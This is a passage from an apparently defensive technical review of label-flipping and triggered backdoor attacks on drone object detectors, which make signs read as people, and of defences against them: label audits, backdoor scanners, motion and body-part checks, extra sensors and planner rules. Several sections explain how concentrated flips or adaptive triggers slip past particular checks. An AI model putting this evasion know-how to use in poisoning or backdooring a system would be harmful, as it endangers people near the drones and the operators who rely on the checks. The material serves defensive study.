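Before training, an inspector can check a random sample of the boxes labelled "person". If the attacker in the running example has relabelled 2,400 signs, 10.7% of those boxes contain a sign, and a sample of 50 has a 99.7% chance of including at least one. If the attacker has relabelled only 240 stop signs, the share is 1.2% and the chance drops to 45%. Raising it to 95% takes a sample of about 250 boxes. An inspector who finds a single mislabelled sign may still take it for an honest mistake.

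Label-error finders help a developer decide which boxes to inspect. The developer trains a detector, runs it on labelled images, and sorts the labels by how strongly the detector's output disagrees with them. A person then reviews the list, starting with the strongest disagreements.

In *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023), Schubert, Kahl and colleagues used the detector's loss to measure disagreement between labels and predictions. They worked with two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, and added the annotated boxes to the first stage's proposals so that every label had at least one prediction to compare. For each proposal, they summed the classification and box losses of both stages. A false label on a sign adds little loss in the first stage, because the box does contain an object, but a lot in the second.

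To test the method, they corrupted 20% of the labels in two datasets, one of daytime street scenes and one of letters pasted into photographs. A quarter of the errors were wrong classes, chosen at random. The rest were missing boxes, displaced boxes and boxes around nothing. They trained detectors on either the original or the corrupted training labels and searched for errors in separate test images.

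They measured the ranking by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks above a randomly chosen non-error. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the street scenes, one of their detectors reached 0.96 when trained on the original labels and 0.92 when trained on corrupted ones. The best F1 score for finding errors fell from 0.57 to 0.36. F1 is lower because errors were a small minority among more than 80,000 proposals, so even a good ranking produced many false alarms. The scores pool all four kinds of error, so they do not show how well the method finds wrong classes alone.

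The researchers also looked for real mistakes by reviewing the 200 proposals with the highest loss in each of four public datasets. Among these 800 proposals they found 58 wrong class labels, 26 of them in the street scenes. The study's much higher precision figures, up to 71.5% on public data and 97% on a company's pictures of car parts, come from searches for missing boxes only.

Later work follows the same idea. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes ObjectLab, a tool that compares predicted boxes with annotated ones and scores the label quality of each image. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a network on labels that the researchers damaged on purpose. They expect their simulated errors to miss some errors found in real data, and a deliberate attack on one class could be among those missed.

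### Why one-way flips are harder to find

Schubert and colleagues prove that, given enough training data, wrong labels usually have a higher loss than correct ones. The proof assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over all the other classes. With C classes, the flip rate must stay below a limit just under (C − 1)/C, or almost 99% for 80 classes. If every false label is "person", the limit is 50%.

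The losses that an ideal detector assigns to the labels of clear signs show the difference:

| False labels on signs | Loss of a correct label | Loss of a false label |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, spread over 79 classes | 0.36 | 5.57 |
| 30%, all "person" | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 60%, all "person" | 0.92 | 0.51 |

At a flip rate of 0.3, the false labels still rank higher, but by a much smaller margin. Their loss is 1.20, and correct labels on blurred or partly hidden objects can easily have the same loss. At 0.6 the order reverses, and the 1,600 remaining correct labels look more suspicious than the 2,400 false ones.

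A reviewer who opens the flagged images would still discover the attack, because the detector would classify one sign after another as a person. Software that automatically replaces disputed labels with the detector's predictions would relabel the remaining signs as people and complete the attack.

Developers often split the data into parts, train on all but one and inspect the part left out. This keeps the detector from memorising the labels under inspection. It doesn't help against a systematic flip, because every part contains roughly the same share of false labels.

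### Auditing labels with an independent network

Dey and Islam tested whether a network that has never trained on the suspect labels can find them more reliably. They took the 1,500 false labels that FLIP uses to plant a backdoor in CIFAR-10. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of these labels were on dogs, about 28% of all the dog pictures, and almost every false label was "cat".

Their simplest check finds the 20 pictures most similar to a given one and counts how many have a different label. They changed only the network that supplied the features for judging similarity. With features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, the AUROC was 0.546, barely better than chance. With DINOv2, which learned its features without labels, it was 0.967. The first network's architecture reached 0.995 when trained on clean labels, so the low score came from fitting the false labels, not from the architecture.

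The poisoned network's loss was also a poor way to find false labels. To catch 90% of the false labels on the dog–cat pair, a filter based on loss would have deleted 29,393 correctly labelled pictures out of 50,000. The loss was calculated on the same labels the network had trained on. Schubert and colleagues had avoided this by searching separate images.

The most effective check against an attacker who did not know about it compared each picture with the average features of every class. It computed each class's average, dropped the 20% of that class's pictures farthest from it, and computed the average again. It then flagged any picture that was closer to another class's average than to that of its own label. When it caught 90% of the false labels, it also flagged 2,082 correctly labelled pictures on the dog–cat pair, but only 69 on a truck–deer pair.

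Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious pictures and retrained the classifier. They compared the result with SPECTRE, the defence that FLIP's inventors recommend, which searches the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels:

| Attack and defence | Pictures deleted | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
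| Truck to deer, class averages with DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, class averages with DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

About 6 points of the remaining dog-to-cat rate are ordinary confusion, since a model trained on clean labels makes the same mistake that often.

A good detection score did not guarantee a safe model. On the dog–cat pair, Confident Learning, a standard label-error finder, had a slightly higher AUROC than the class-average method (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of pictures, the attack succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the class-average method. The two results can differ because AUROC measures the entire ranking, while a developer deletes only the pictures at the top.

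The class-average check was also easy to evade. It detected only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it, while the count of disagreeing neighbours detected 58.5% of the same flips. An attacker could place 579 flips when trying to evade the class-average check, but only 5 when trying to evade the neighbour count.

Signs and people look about as different as trucks and deer, so many sign-to-person flips should be easy to find this way. A concentrated attack could still defeat the neighbour count. If 240 of 400 stop signs are labelled "person", most of a stop sign's nearest neighbours are other stop signs, and 60% of those have the false label. The count then passes the false labels and flags the 160 correct ones, because it treats the majority label as the right one.

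In theory, class averages would handle this case better. The boxes labelled "person" still contain almost only people, and those labelled "traffic sign" contain only signs, so a relabelled stop sign should lie closer to the average sign than to the average person. This should hold even with 2,400 flips, when people still fill 89% of the "person" boxes. The developer would have to check the contents of each box instead of the whole picture, and Dey and Islam did not test this. They caution that DINOv2, which already recognises CIFAR-10's classes well, may be less useful on unfamiliar material such as satellite images. Small, blurred signs filmed from a drone could pose a similar problem.

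The extra computing time is not much of an obstacle. Extracting the features, checking the labels and doing one training run took 8% longer than training alone. SPECTRE took twice as long as training alone, because the developer must first train a network on the suspect data.

### Relabelling and training that tolerates wrong labels

Deleting a suspicious example is simple for an image classifier but not for a detector, which learns to treat any unannotated area as background. If a developer deletes a false "person" box on a traffic sign but keeps the image, the detector learns to ignore the sign. The developer has to delete the whole image, exclude that area from the loss, or correct the label.

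Paudice and colleagues proposed correcting labels automatically. Their method gives each training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours if the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold. They tested it on three two-class tasks, each with 100 training examples: diagnosing breast cancer, telling handwritten ones from sevens, and filtering spam. With 20% of the labels flipped, correction returned the error rate to about its clean level on the medical and spam data and slightly above it on the digits. With no attack, the method made the classifier slightly worse because it changed some correct labels.

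The method needs a small set of trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours, and most of the labels around each false one must be correct. Paudice and colleagues left for future work attacks in which the false labels support one another, as they do in the attack on stop signs. Because most of the stop signs are labelled "person", the method would probably relabel the other 160 too and raise the flip rate from 60% to 100%.

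Other methods change the training and leave the labels as they are. In co-teaching, two networks train together, and each selects the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. The developer has to estimate what share of the examples to leave out. Schubert and colleagues cite a version for detectors that find tartar on dental X-rays. Co-teaching relies on networks learning common patterns before exceptions. If 60% of signs are labelled "person", the false label is the common pattern, and the networks may discard the correctly labelled signs.

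Loss correction can work even when more than half of the traffic-sign labels have been flipped to "person", provided the developer knows the flip rate r. Suppose the model gives an object a probability s of being a sign and p of being a person. Training compares the recorded labels with the probabilities expected after the flips, which are p + rs for "person" and (1 − r)s for "traffic sign". If r is 0.6, clear signs are labelled "person" 60% of the time and "traffic sign" 40% of the time. The expected probabilities match these rates when s is 1, so the model learns to classify the signs correctly even though most of their labels are wrong.

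A developer could estimate r by having a trusted reviewer check a sample of signs. If 60 of 100 have the label "person", the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. An average is misleading, though, when the attacker has concentrated the flips. In the attack on stop signs, r averages 0.06 over all signs but is 0.6 for stop signs. For a stop sign, the corrected training then looks for a p that satisfies

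$$p + 0.06\,(1-p) = 0.6$$

The solution is p = 0.57, so the model still classifies stop signs as people. Correcting for each kind of sign separately would fix this, but the developer would have to know which kinds to separate.

### Defences against triggered flips

Defenders can look for a visible trigger in the images as well as checking the labels. AutoDetect, proposed by Liezenga and colleagues, searches training images for patches that look out of place. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder tends to reconstruct unusual patches poorly, so AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error over small squares and flags an image if any square's average is unusually high.

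The researchers trained the autoencoder on MS-COCO. For the military pictures, they needed only 99 images from the same dataset, assumed to be clean, to establish what a normal error looks like. With a colourful patch 25 pixels wide in pictures 320 pixels wide, AUROC was 0.94 on the military set and about 0.97 on MS-COCO and PASCAL VOC.

Small patches were hard to detect. With squares 25 pixels wide, AUROC on MS-COCO fell to 0.53 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.50 for a 10-pixel one. Matching the squares to the patch size raised these figures to 0.83 and 0.63, but a defender does not know that size in advance. The sticker in the earlier drone example, 4 pixels wide at 7 metres, would be 2 pixels wide in a picture of this size.

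AutoDetect's usefulness also depends on the share of poisoned images. It classified 95% of the PASCAL VOC images correctly when half of them were poisoned. If it errs equally often on clean and poisoned images and only 100 of 10,000 are poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. That may be acceptable if people review the flagged images manually. The researchers did not retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so the effect of removing them on the attack is unknown. Like the explanation methods that Ottun tested, AutoDetect examines pixels, so it cannot find a plain label flip.

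*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a method for checking a trained detector for backdoors. DistScan runs the detector on clean images and collects its predictions before non-maximum suppression removes overlapping boxes. It then compares how often each class appears in these predictions with that class's share of the training data. Backdoor training shifts the predictions even when no trigger is present, and DistScan flags a detector whose shift exceeds a threshold. It needs the raw predictions, the training data's class counts and some clean images, but not the model's weights or knowledge of the trigger.

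The main test covered 288 detectors, a quarter of them clean, built with YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. On average, DistScan classified 97% of them correctly. This figure is optimistic because, for each comparison, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the same detectors. The triggers also had drastic effects. In the misclassification attack, a trigger made the detector label every object in the picture as the target class, and the researchers kept only backdoored detectors whose mAP fell below 0.05 when the trigger was present. In tests on 360 more detectors, with other attacks and two other designs, the average AUROC was 0.87.

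DistScan's accuracy depends on how it is set up. For Faster R-CNN, it worked best on cropped pictures of single objects. With full images from PASCAL VOC, its accuracy fell from 96% to 68%.

A backdoor that affects only marked signs would probably shift the predictions less than these attacks did. A plain flip could also be missed if the class counts come from the poisoned annotation file. In the running example, people make up 83% of the boxes, but after 2,400 flips their share in the file is 93%. A detector that has learned the flips would match the false figure, so DistScan would be unlikely to flag it.

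*ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cleans each picture before detection and leaves the detector unchanged. It makes 45 damaged copies of the picture, for instance with added blur, noise or artificial snow, and repairs each copy with an image-generating model. The detector then processes all the copies. Triggers often do not survive the range of damage that real objects tend to withstand, so ODPure groups similar boxes of the same class, discards groups with too few boxes and keeps the highest-scoring box from each remaining group.

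The target class in these tests was "person", as in the running example. Without the defence, the attacks on MS-COCO listed here succeeded 88% to 99.8% of the time. With it, the success rates were:

| Detector and attack | Chessboard trigger | Poké Ball sticker | Plain white patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, objects read as people | 1.5% | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| YOLOv5, person invented | 0.0% | 29.2% | 57.0% |
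| Faster R-CNN, objects read as people | 16.3% | 34.9% | 70.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, person invented | 0.0% | 12.0% | 51.2% |

Zeng and colleagues chose the sticker and the white patch to imitate an attacker who knows about the defence. A white patch has little texture for the damage to disrupt, and the repair can preserve it as part of the scene. They write that ODPure still cut the success rate of such plain triggers by over 60%, but their detailed results show reductions of at most 56%, and as little as 22% for objects read as people.

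ODPure needs no training data and no access to the detector's internals. It takes about 15 seconds per picture on a desktop graphics card, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 150 metres, so in its present form it suits checking recorded images better than navigation. It also does not protect against an untriggered flip, because a poisoned detector would read the sign as a person in most of the 45 copies, and ODPure would count that agreement as evidence of a real person.

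### What signed dataset records prove

A digital signature on the label file, like a published hash, reveals later changes but not labels that were false from the start. The annotation team signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the team signed. The check also passes if the false labels come from someone who has stolen the key or has permission to approve new versions.

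Signed records are more useful if they also store who drew or changed each box. A developer could compare two versions and find, for example, that 2,400 labels were changed from "traffic sign" to "person" on one afternoon. For labels that were false from the start, the developer could compare annotators. One who labelled 60% of signs as people would stand out if the others did so for 1%, unless the attacker worked through many accounts. The records can identify an account, but not whether its owner was malicious, careless or hacked.

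### European requirements for training data

The EU's AI Act addresses label quality and poisoning in systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* page summarises the duty to use relevant, representative and error-free data for training, validation and testing. The article's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 10 Data and Data Governance*, requires suitable practices for recording the data's origin and for preparing it, including annotation and labelling. Recital 67, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), extends the aim to labels but softens it to data that is "to the best extent possible free of errors".

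*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes Article 15, which calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning "where appropriate". The quoted passages do not prescribe a particular test, such as a confusion table or a search for label errors.

The dates for these duties changed when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and the EU's main aviation regulation. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for high-risk systems among the changes.

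For aircraft, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, is to set the details. It has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the Act's high-risk requirements. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the proposal's publication date as 10 November 2025. A related EASA rulemaking document lists manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA describes the evidence it expects for an AI system, including controls on how developers collect, select and label data and on whether the data represent the conditions of use. Its machine-learning guidance includes a separate step for "data and learning verification". A manufacturer could include a trusted test set and a label audit in that evidence.

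## Tests of defences that work during flight

If a poisoned detector passes every check before deployment, another system on the drone has to correct its false person detections before the planner acts on them. This requires evidence that doesn't come from the flipped labels, such as an object's motion, parts or heat. Researchers have tested several such checks, mostly for cars and against attackers who alter the scene in front of the camera.

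### Comparing the class with the motion

PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), tests whether an object moves like the class the detector has given it. It ignores the pixels and uses only the track, the record of the object's box from frame to frame. For each frame, a small recurrent network combines the box's centre coordinates, height and width with a running summary of the earlier frames and predicts a class. Once the track has at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's.

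To test PercepGuard, Man and colleagues digitally added patterns to cars in dashcam videos so that the detector labelled the cars as people. PercepGuard detected more than 99% of these attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary objects. An attacker who knows about the check can design the pattern to change the bounding box too, for instance from wide to tall. Against the largest patterns of this kind, the detection rate fell to 86%.

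The researchers then gave the network the speed of the car carrying the camera and the relative speed of the object. With this information the detection rate was 99%, although that figure comes from simulated driving and the 86% from real videos. Speed helps because a person can't keep pace with a car travelling at 30 miles per hour. In trials with real vehicles, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed happened at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

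Man and colleagues calculate that five frames take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 8 metres in 0.8 seconds, about half its stopping distance in the earlier example.

### Checking for a head and limbs

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's parts instead. One network crops each object out of the picture, and another marks key points on it, such as a person's head, torso and limbs or a vehicle's wheels and bumpers. The program draws a box around each set of points and can pair it with a detector box of the same class if their IoU is at least 0.5. If it cannot pair every detector box with exactly one set of points, it raises an alarm. Otherwise, a third network checks whether the parts move plausibly over several frames.

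A sign labelled "person" should fail this check because its box contains no human parts. Muller and colleagues tested this case by making a detector label stop signs in dashcam videos as pedestrians. They compared VOGUES with PercepGuard and two other defences: KEMLP, which applies rules about features such as shape and colour, and SCEME, which compares an object with the rest of the scene.

| Defence | Misread stop signs detected | False alarms |
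|---|---|---|
| VOGUES | 98.5% | 1.8% |
| PercepGuard | 99% | 5% |
| KEMLP | 93.8% | 0% |
| SCEME | 81.7% | 8.3% |

The detector in this test makes the same error as in the running example, but for a different reason, because its training data was clean. The difference matters little for VOGUES if its own networks were trained on other data. PercepGuard's two figures are the same as the main results of the original study, where most attacks made the detector label cars as people, so they may not come from a new test on signs.

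The false-alarm rate for VOGUES is also uncertain. Muller and colleagues report 1.78% for driving, 2.98% for surveillance and 3.29% overall, but an overall rate cannot be higher than both of the rates it combines. Based on their sample sizes, the overall rate should be about 2.3%.

An alarm doesn't always show which detection is false. If the detector reports six people and the program finds five sets of human parts, the published algorithm stops once it finds that the counts differ. A drone's planner needs the doubtful detection identified, so a developer would have to make the algorithm continue matching sets of parts to boxes and flag the box left over.

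### Why a standing person is the hard case

A few seconds of motion can reveal that a moving car has been mislabelled "person", but not that a sign has. A person waiting for a bus is as still as a sign, so when a drone flies past, all of their apparent motion comes from the drone and both move across the picture in the same way.

If PercepGuard does detect misread signs, it probably relies on the shape of the box. A square sign has a square box, while a person 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide has a box 3.4 times as tall as it is wide. This difference nearly disappears if the annotators included the post in the sign's box, because a sign 0.75 metres wide that reaches 2.5 metres above the ground then has a box 3.3 times as tall as it is wide.

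Checking for body parts separates people from signs better, since a standing person has limbs and most signs don't. Pedestrian crossing signs are an exception, because the figure on them has a head, a torso and legs. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that VOGUES cannot detect invented objects that look real to a human, and a printed figure might pass the check for a similar reason. An attacker who knew about the check could relabel only these signs.

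The check can also reject real people. With the drone camera described earlier, a person 20 metres away is about 32 pixels tall, and an arm is about 2 pixels wide. From directly above, little more than a head and shoulders is visible. If the network finds no limbs, the program will treat a real person like a misread sign.

Both checks also have to learn from labels. If a developer trains PercepGuard's network on the poisoned data, the tracks labelled "person" will include signs, and the network will learn that a person can be square and stationary. Key points are harder to poison this way, because changing a sign's class name to "person" does not add false positions for elbows and knees to the training data.

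### Later systems and attacks on them

Some newer systems try to correct the label as well as raise an alarm. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents one that combines several physical cues and suggests what the true class may be. A vehicle's path with the defence differed from its path without it by less than 3 centimetres on average in each direction, so the defence hardly disturbed normal driving.

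*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) goes further and lets motion overrule appearance. For every object, the system calculates one set of class probabilities from appearance, P, and another from motion, Q. It measures how much they disagree:

$$E = \sum_c (P_c - Q_c)\,\log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

If E is above 0.2, the system uses the class that the object's motion makes most likely. If an object's appearance gives probabilities of 0.9 for "person" and 0.1 for "car", but its motion gives 0.2 and 0.8, E is about 2.5 and the label becomes "car". In one test, the system restored the true class of 92.1% of misread objects, compared with 86.5% for PhySense. The system's rate fell to 72.4% when the attacker knew the method and designed the pattern to keep E low.

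This system would not correct the error in the running example. Its classes are pedestrians, bicycles, cars, buses and trucks, so a sign misread as a person could only keep that label or be relabelled as another road user. Overruling the detector is also riskier than raising an alarm, because the same rule could relabel a real person standing still as a parked car.

Results with the umbrella attack on drones cast doubt on the claim, in the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency* (Muller, Wang and colleagues, 2025), that the approach is a universal defence against attacks on autonomous systems. Xie and colleagues cut PercepGuard's detection rate from 61% to 3% by adapting their pattern to it, and a plain umbrella set off VOGUES 66% of the time. On a rainy day, a drone with such a check might raise false alarms about most of the people carrying umbrellas.

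The published timings come from a laptop and a workstation, not from a drone. VOGUES processed 23 frames a second on a laptop with a modest graphics card. Its four steps take 71 milliseconds in total, but frames at that rate are 43 milliseconds apart, so it presumably works on several frames at once. Each result would still arrive at least 71 milliseconds after its frame, and a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in that time. The 2026 system needed 19 milliseconds per frame and PhySense 42, in tests on a machine with two graphics cards rated at 300 watts each, far more power than a small drone can spare for computing. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that limits on size, weight and power already keep many conventional security measures off small drones.

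### Other sensors and maps

A sensor that measures something other than colour and shape can provide evidence that the flipped labels have not affected. Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos (2026), in *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques*, cover two such ideas in an EU project on AI for vehicles and drones: using an infrared camera as a fallback for a colour camera, and comparing a detector's boxes with the output of a network that classifies every pixel. Each cross-check can wrongly reject some real people:

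| Cross-check | Typical sign | Person standing still | Real person it may reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height from a depth sensor | under a metre, raised off the ground | about 1.7 metres, feet on the ground | a child, or somebody sitting or lying down |
| Thermal camera | close to the temperature around it | usually warmer | anyone on a hot day |
| Radar | strong echo when facing the sensor | weaker echo, slight movement | somebody next to a metal post |
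| Map of known signs | at a recorded position | anywhere | somebody waiting beside a sign |

A depth sensor has to measure the object's size to be useful here, because confirming that the object is solid doesn't distinguish a sign from a person. In the running example, a sign 20 metres away is 14 pixels tall, which corresponds to a height of about 0.7 metres. A small stereo camera, with lenses 5 centimetres apart and a matching error of 0.2 pixels, could misjudge the distance by about 4 metres. The estimated height would still be between 0.6 and 0.9 metres, well below an adult's. If the box includes the post, this check fails in the same way as the test of box shape.

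A thermal detector is independent of a colour detector only if their training labels were drawn separately. Developers who film the same scene with both cameras can save work by drawing boxes on the colour pictures and copying them to the thermal ones. Each flipped label then goes into both training sets, and the thermal detector learns that an object as cold as a sign can be a person.

Maps can also have the error. If the company made its map by running the poisoned detector over survey footage, the signs will be missing from it. Even a correct map can't show whether someone is standing in front of a sign. Satellite positions can be wrong by several metres, so a rule that ignores any "person" near a recorded sign would create a blind area at crossings and bus stops, where people often wait.

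A fleet can, however, extend the motion test from seconds to days. A person may stand still for ten minutes, but an object that drones detect as a person at the same spot on ten different days is almost certainly something else. The operator can send pictures of the object to a human reviewer, who corrects the labels before the next round of training. This repairs the detector without programming any drone to ignore that spot.

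### A second detector with separate labels

Requiring two detectors to agree before the drone acts fails as a defence if both learned from the same labels. Ideal scores depend only on the labels, so at a flip rate of 0.6, two ideal detectors of different designs both give a clear sign a "person" score of 0.6. Real detectors differ somewhat, but Dunnett and colleagues found that the same kind of poisoned data worked on four different designs. Agreement between two such detectors could make matters worse, because the planner might treat it as confirmation that the person is real.

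A detector trained on separately labelled data would not share the error. If the poisoned detector reads 90% of signs as people, the other reads 1% of them that way, and their errors are independent, both will make the mistake on only 0.9% of signs. However, requiring both detectors to agree lowers recall for real people. If each finds 90% of them, both find only 81%, so the share of people the drone fails to react to rises from 10% to 19%.

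If the drone reacts when either detector reports a person, it finds 99% of real people, but the second detector no longer removes any false detections. A developer could still require both detectors to agree, and miss fewer people, by giving the second detector a very low confidence threshold. A person it scores at 0.1 would then still count, while most signs would score lower.

The datasets also have to be independent in practice, but the same annotation contractor or "teacher" model may have labelled both. The two detectors may even start from the same downloaded weights. Chan and colleagues found that a backdoor that makes a detector report nonexistent people survived fine-tuning on clean images, so a backdoor in the shared weights could end up in both detectors. Using a vision-language model avoids relying on the company's own labels, but a printed sign can change its answer, as in the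 tests by Burbano and colleagues.

A second detector can avoid doubling the computing load by examining only the parts of the picture that the first one labelled "person", and only once or twice for each track. Used this way, it can flag false "person" labels but cannot find people the first detector missed.

### A simple controller with fixed limits

None of these checks is certain to catch a false person, so a developer also needs a way to limit the damage. In runtime assurance, a monitor continually compares the drone's state with a few fixed limits, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance from obstacles. If the main software is about to breach a limit, a backup controller takes over. Engineers can verify this controller thoroughly because it does little more than brake, climb or hold position. Once the drone is safe again, the main software resumes control.

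The monitor has to act while the backup controller can still succeed. In the earlier example, a drone swerved around a false person at 10 metres per second and hit a lamp post that came into view 12 metres ahead. A monitor that reacts only when the post appears is too late, because the drone needs 15.5 metres to stop. It has to limit the speed according to how far the drone can see. With 12 metres of clear view and a margin of 2 metres, the highest safe speed v satisfies

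$$0.3\,v + \frac{v^2}{8} = 10$$

At about 7.8 metres per second, the drone would have stopped 2 metres from the post despite misreading the sign.

This protection works only if the monitor does not use the poisoned detector. If the monitor relies on that detector to enforce a minimum distance from people, a sign misread as a person can trigger the backup controller directly. A monitor that uses only a distance sensor avoids this problem, but it cannot keep the drone farther from people than from walls. The same is true of PX4's Collision Prevention.

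Runtime assurance also does little to prevent needless waiting. A drone hovering in front of a sign is not flying too fast, too low or too close to anything, so it breaches no limit until its battery runs low. A developer could add a time limit on hovering, but landing would be a poor default when the limit expires, because choosing a safe spot may again depend on detecting people.

### Obeying or ignoring a doubtful person

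When a check contradicts the detector, the planner still has to select a response. Man and colleagues recommend sending it a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object. Muller and colleagues suggest driving more cautiously after one alert and handing control to a human after several. This advice helps less against attacks that create a false person than against those that disguise a real hazard, because excessive caution is the harm that a false person causes.

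As an illustration, assume that a drone passes 200 misread signs and 10 real people in a day. A check marks 98% of the signs as doubtful, but also 2% of the people. The planner stops for every detection the check accepts and follows one of three rules for the rest:

| Rule for a doubtful person | Needless stops per day | Real people denied the usual precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 200 | none |
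| Ignore | 4 | one every five days, passed at full speed |
| Slow down | 4, plus 196 slow passes | one every five days, passed slowly |

Ignoring doubtful detections of people removes nearly all the needless stops, but a fleet of 100 such drones would detect and then disregard 20 people a day. Although many of them would be standing clear of the drone's path, the rule is still hard to defend because the drone had correctly identified them.

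The choice depends on how the costs compare. If a needless stop costs $C_f$ and ignoring a real person costs $C_m$ on average, stopping is the better choice when the probability that the person is real exceeds

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If ignoring a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the drone should stop whenever the chance that a detection is a real person is above about 1 in 10,000. Among the doubtful detections in the table, about 1 in 1,000 is a real person, so the drone should stop for them even though almost all of them are signs.

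A second check of the same quality would change the answer if its errors were independent of the first's. Only about 1 in 48,000 of the detections that both checks doubted would then be a real person, which is below the threshold. But independence is doubtful, because a small, distant or half-hidden person may have no visible limbs, an uncertain height and little contrast in a thermal image, and so fail every check at once.

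Slowing down avoids much of the dilemma. At 3 metres per second, the drone in the earlier braking example can stop within about 2 metres, so it can approach a possible person and look again from closer up, where limbs and height are easier to measure. Slowing from 10 metres per second to 3 for a 20-metre stretch adds about 6 seconds, including braking and accelerating. With a 30-second limit on hovering, 200 full stops a day would take 100 minutes, while 4 stops and 196 slow passes would take about 22, so the attack would waste much less time and battery power.

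In an emergency landing, the drone may not have time to look at a site twice. If the detector reports a person at every site within reach, the planner cannot reject them all. It can instead use the checks to rank the sites, prefer the one where the report is most doubtful, and descend as slowly as the battery allows in case somebody is there.
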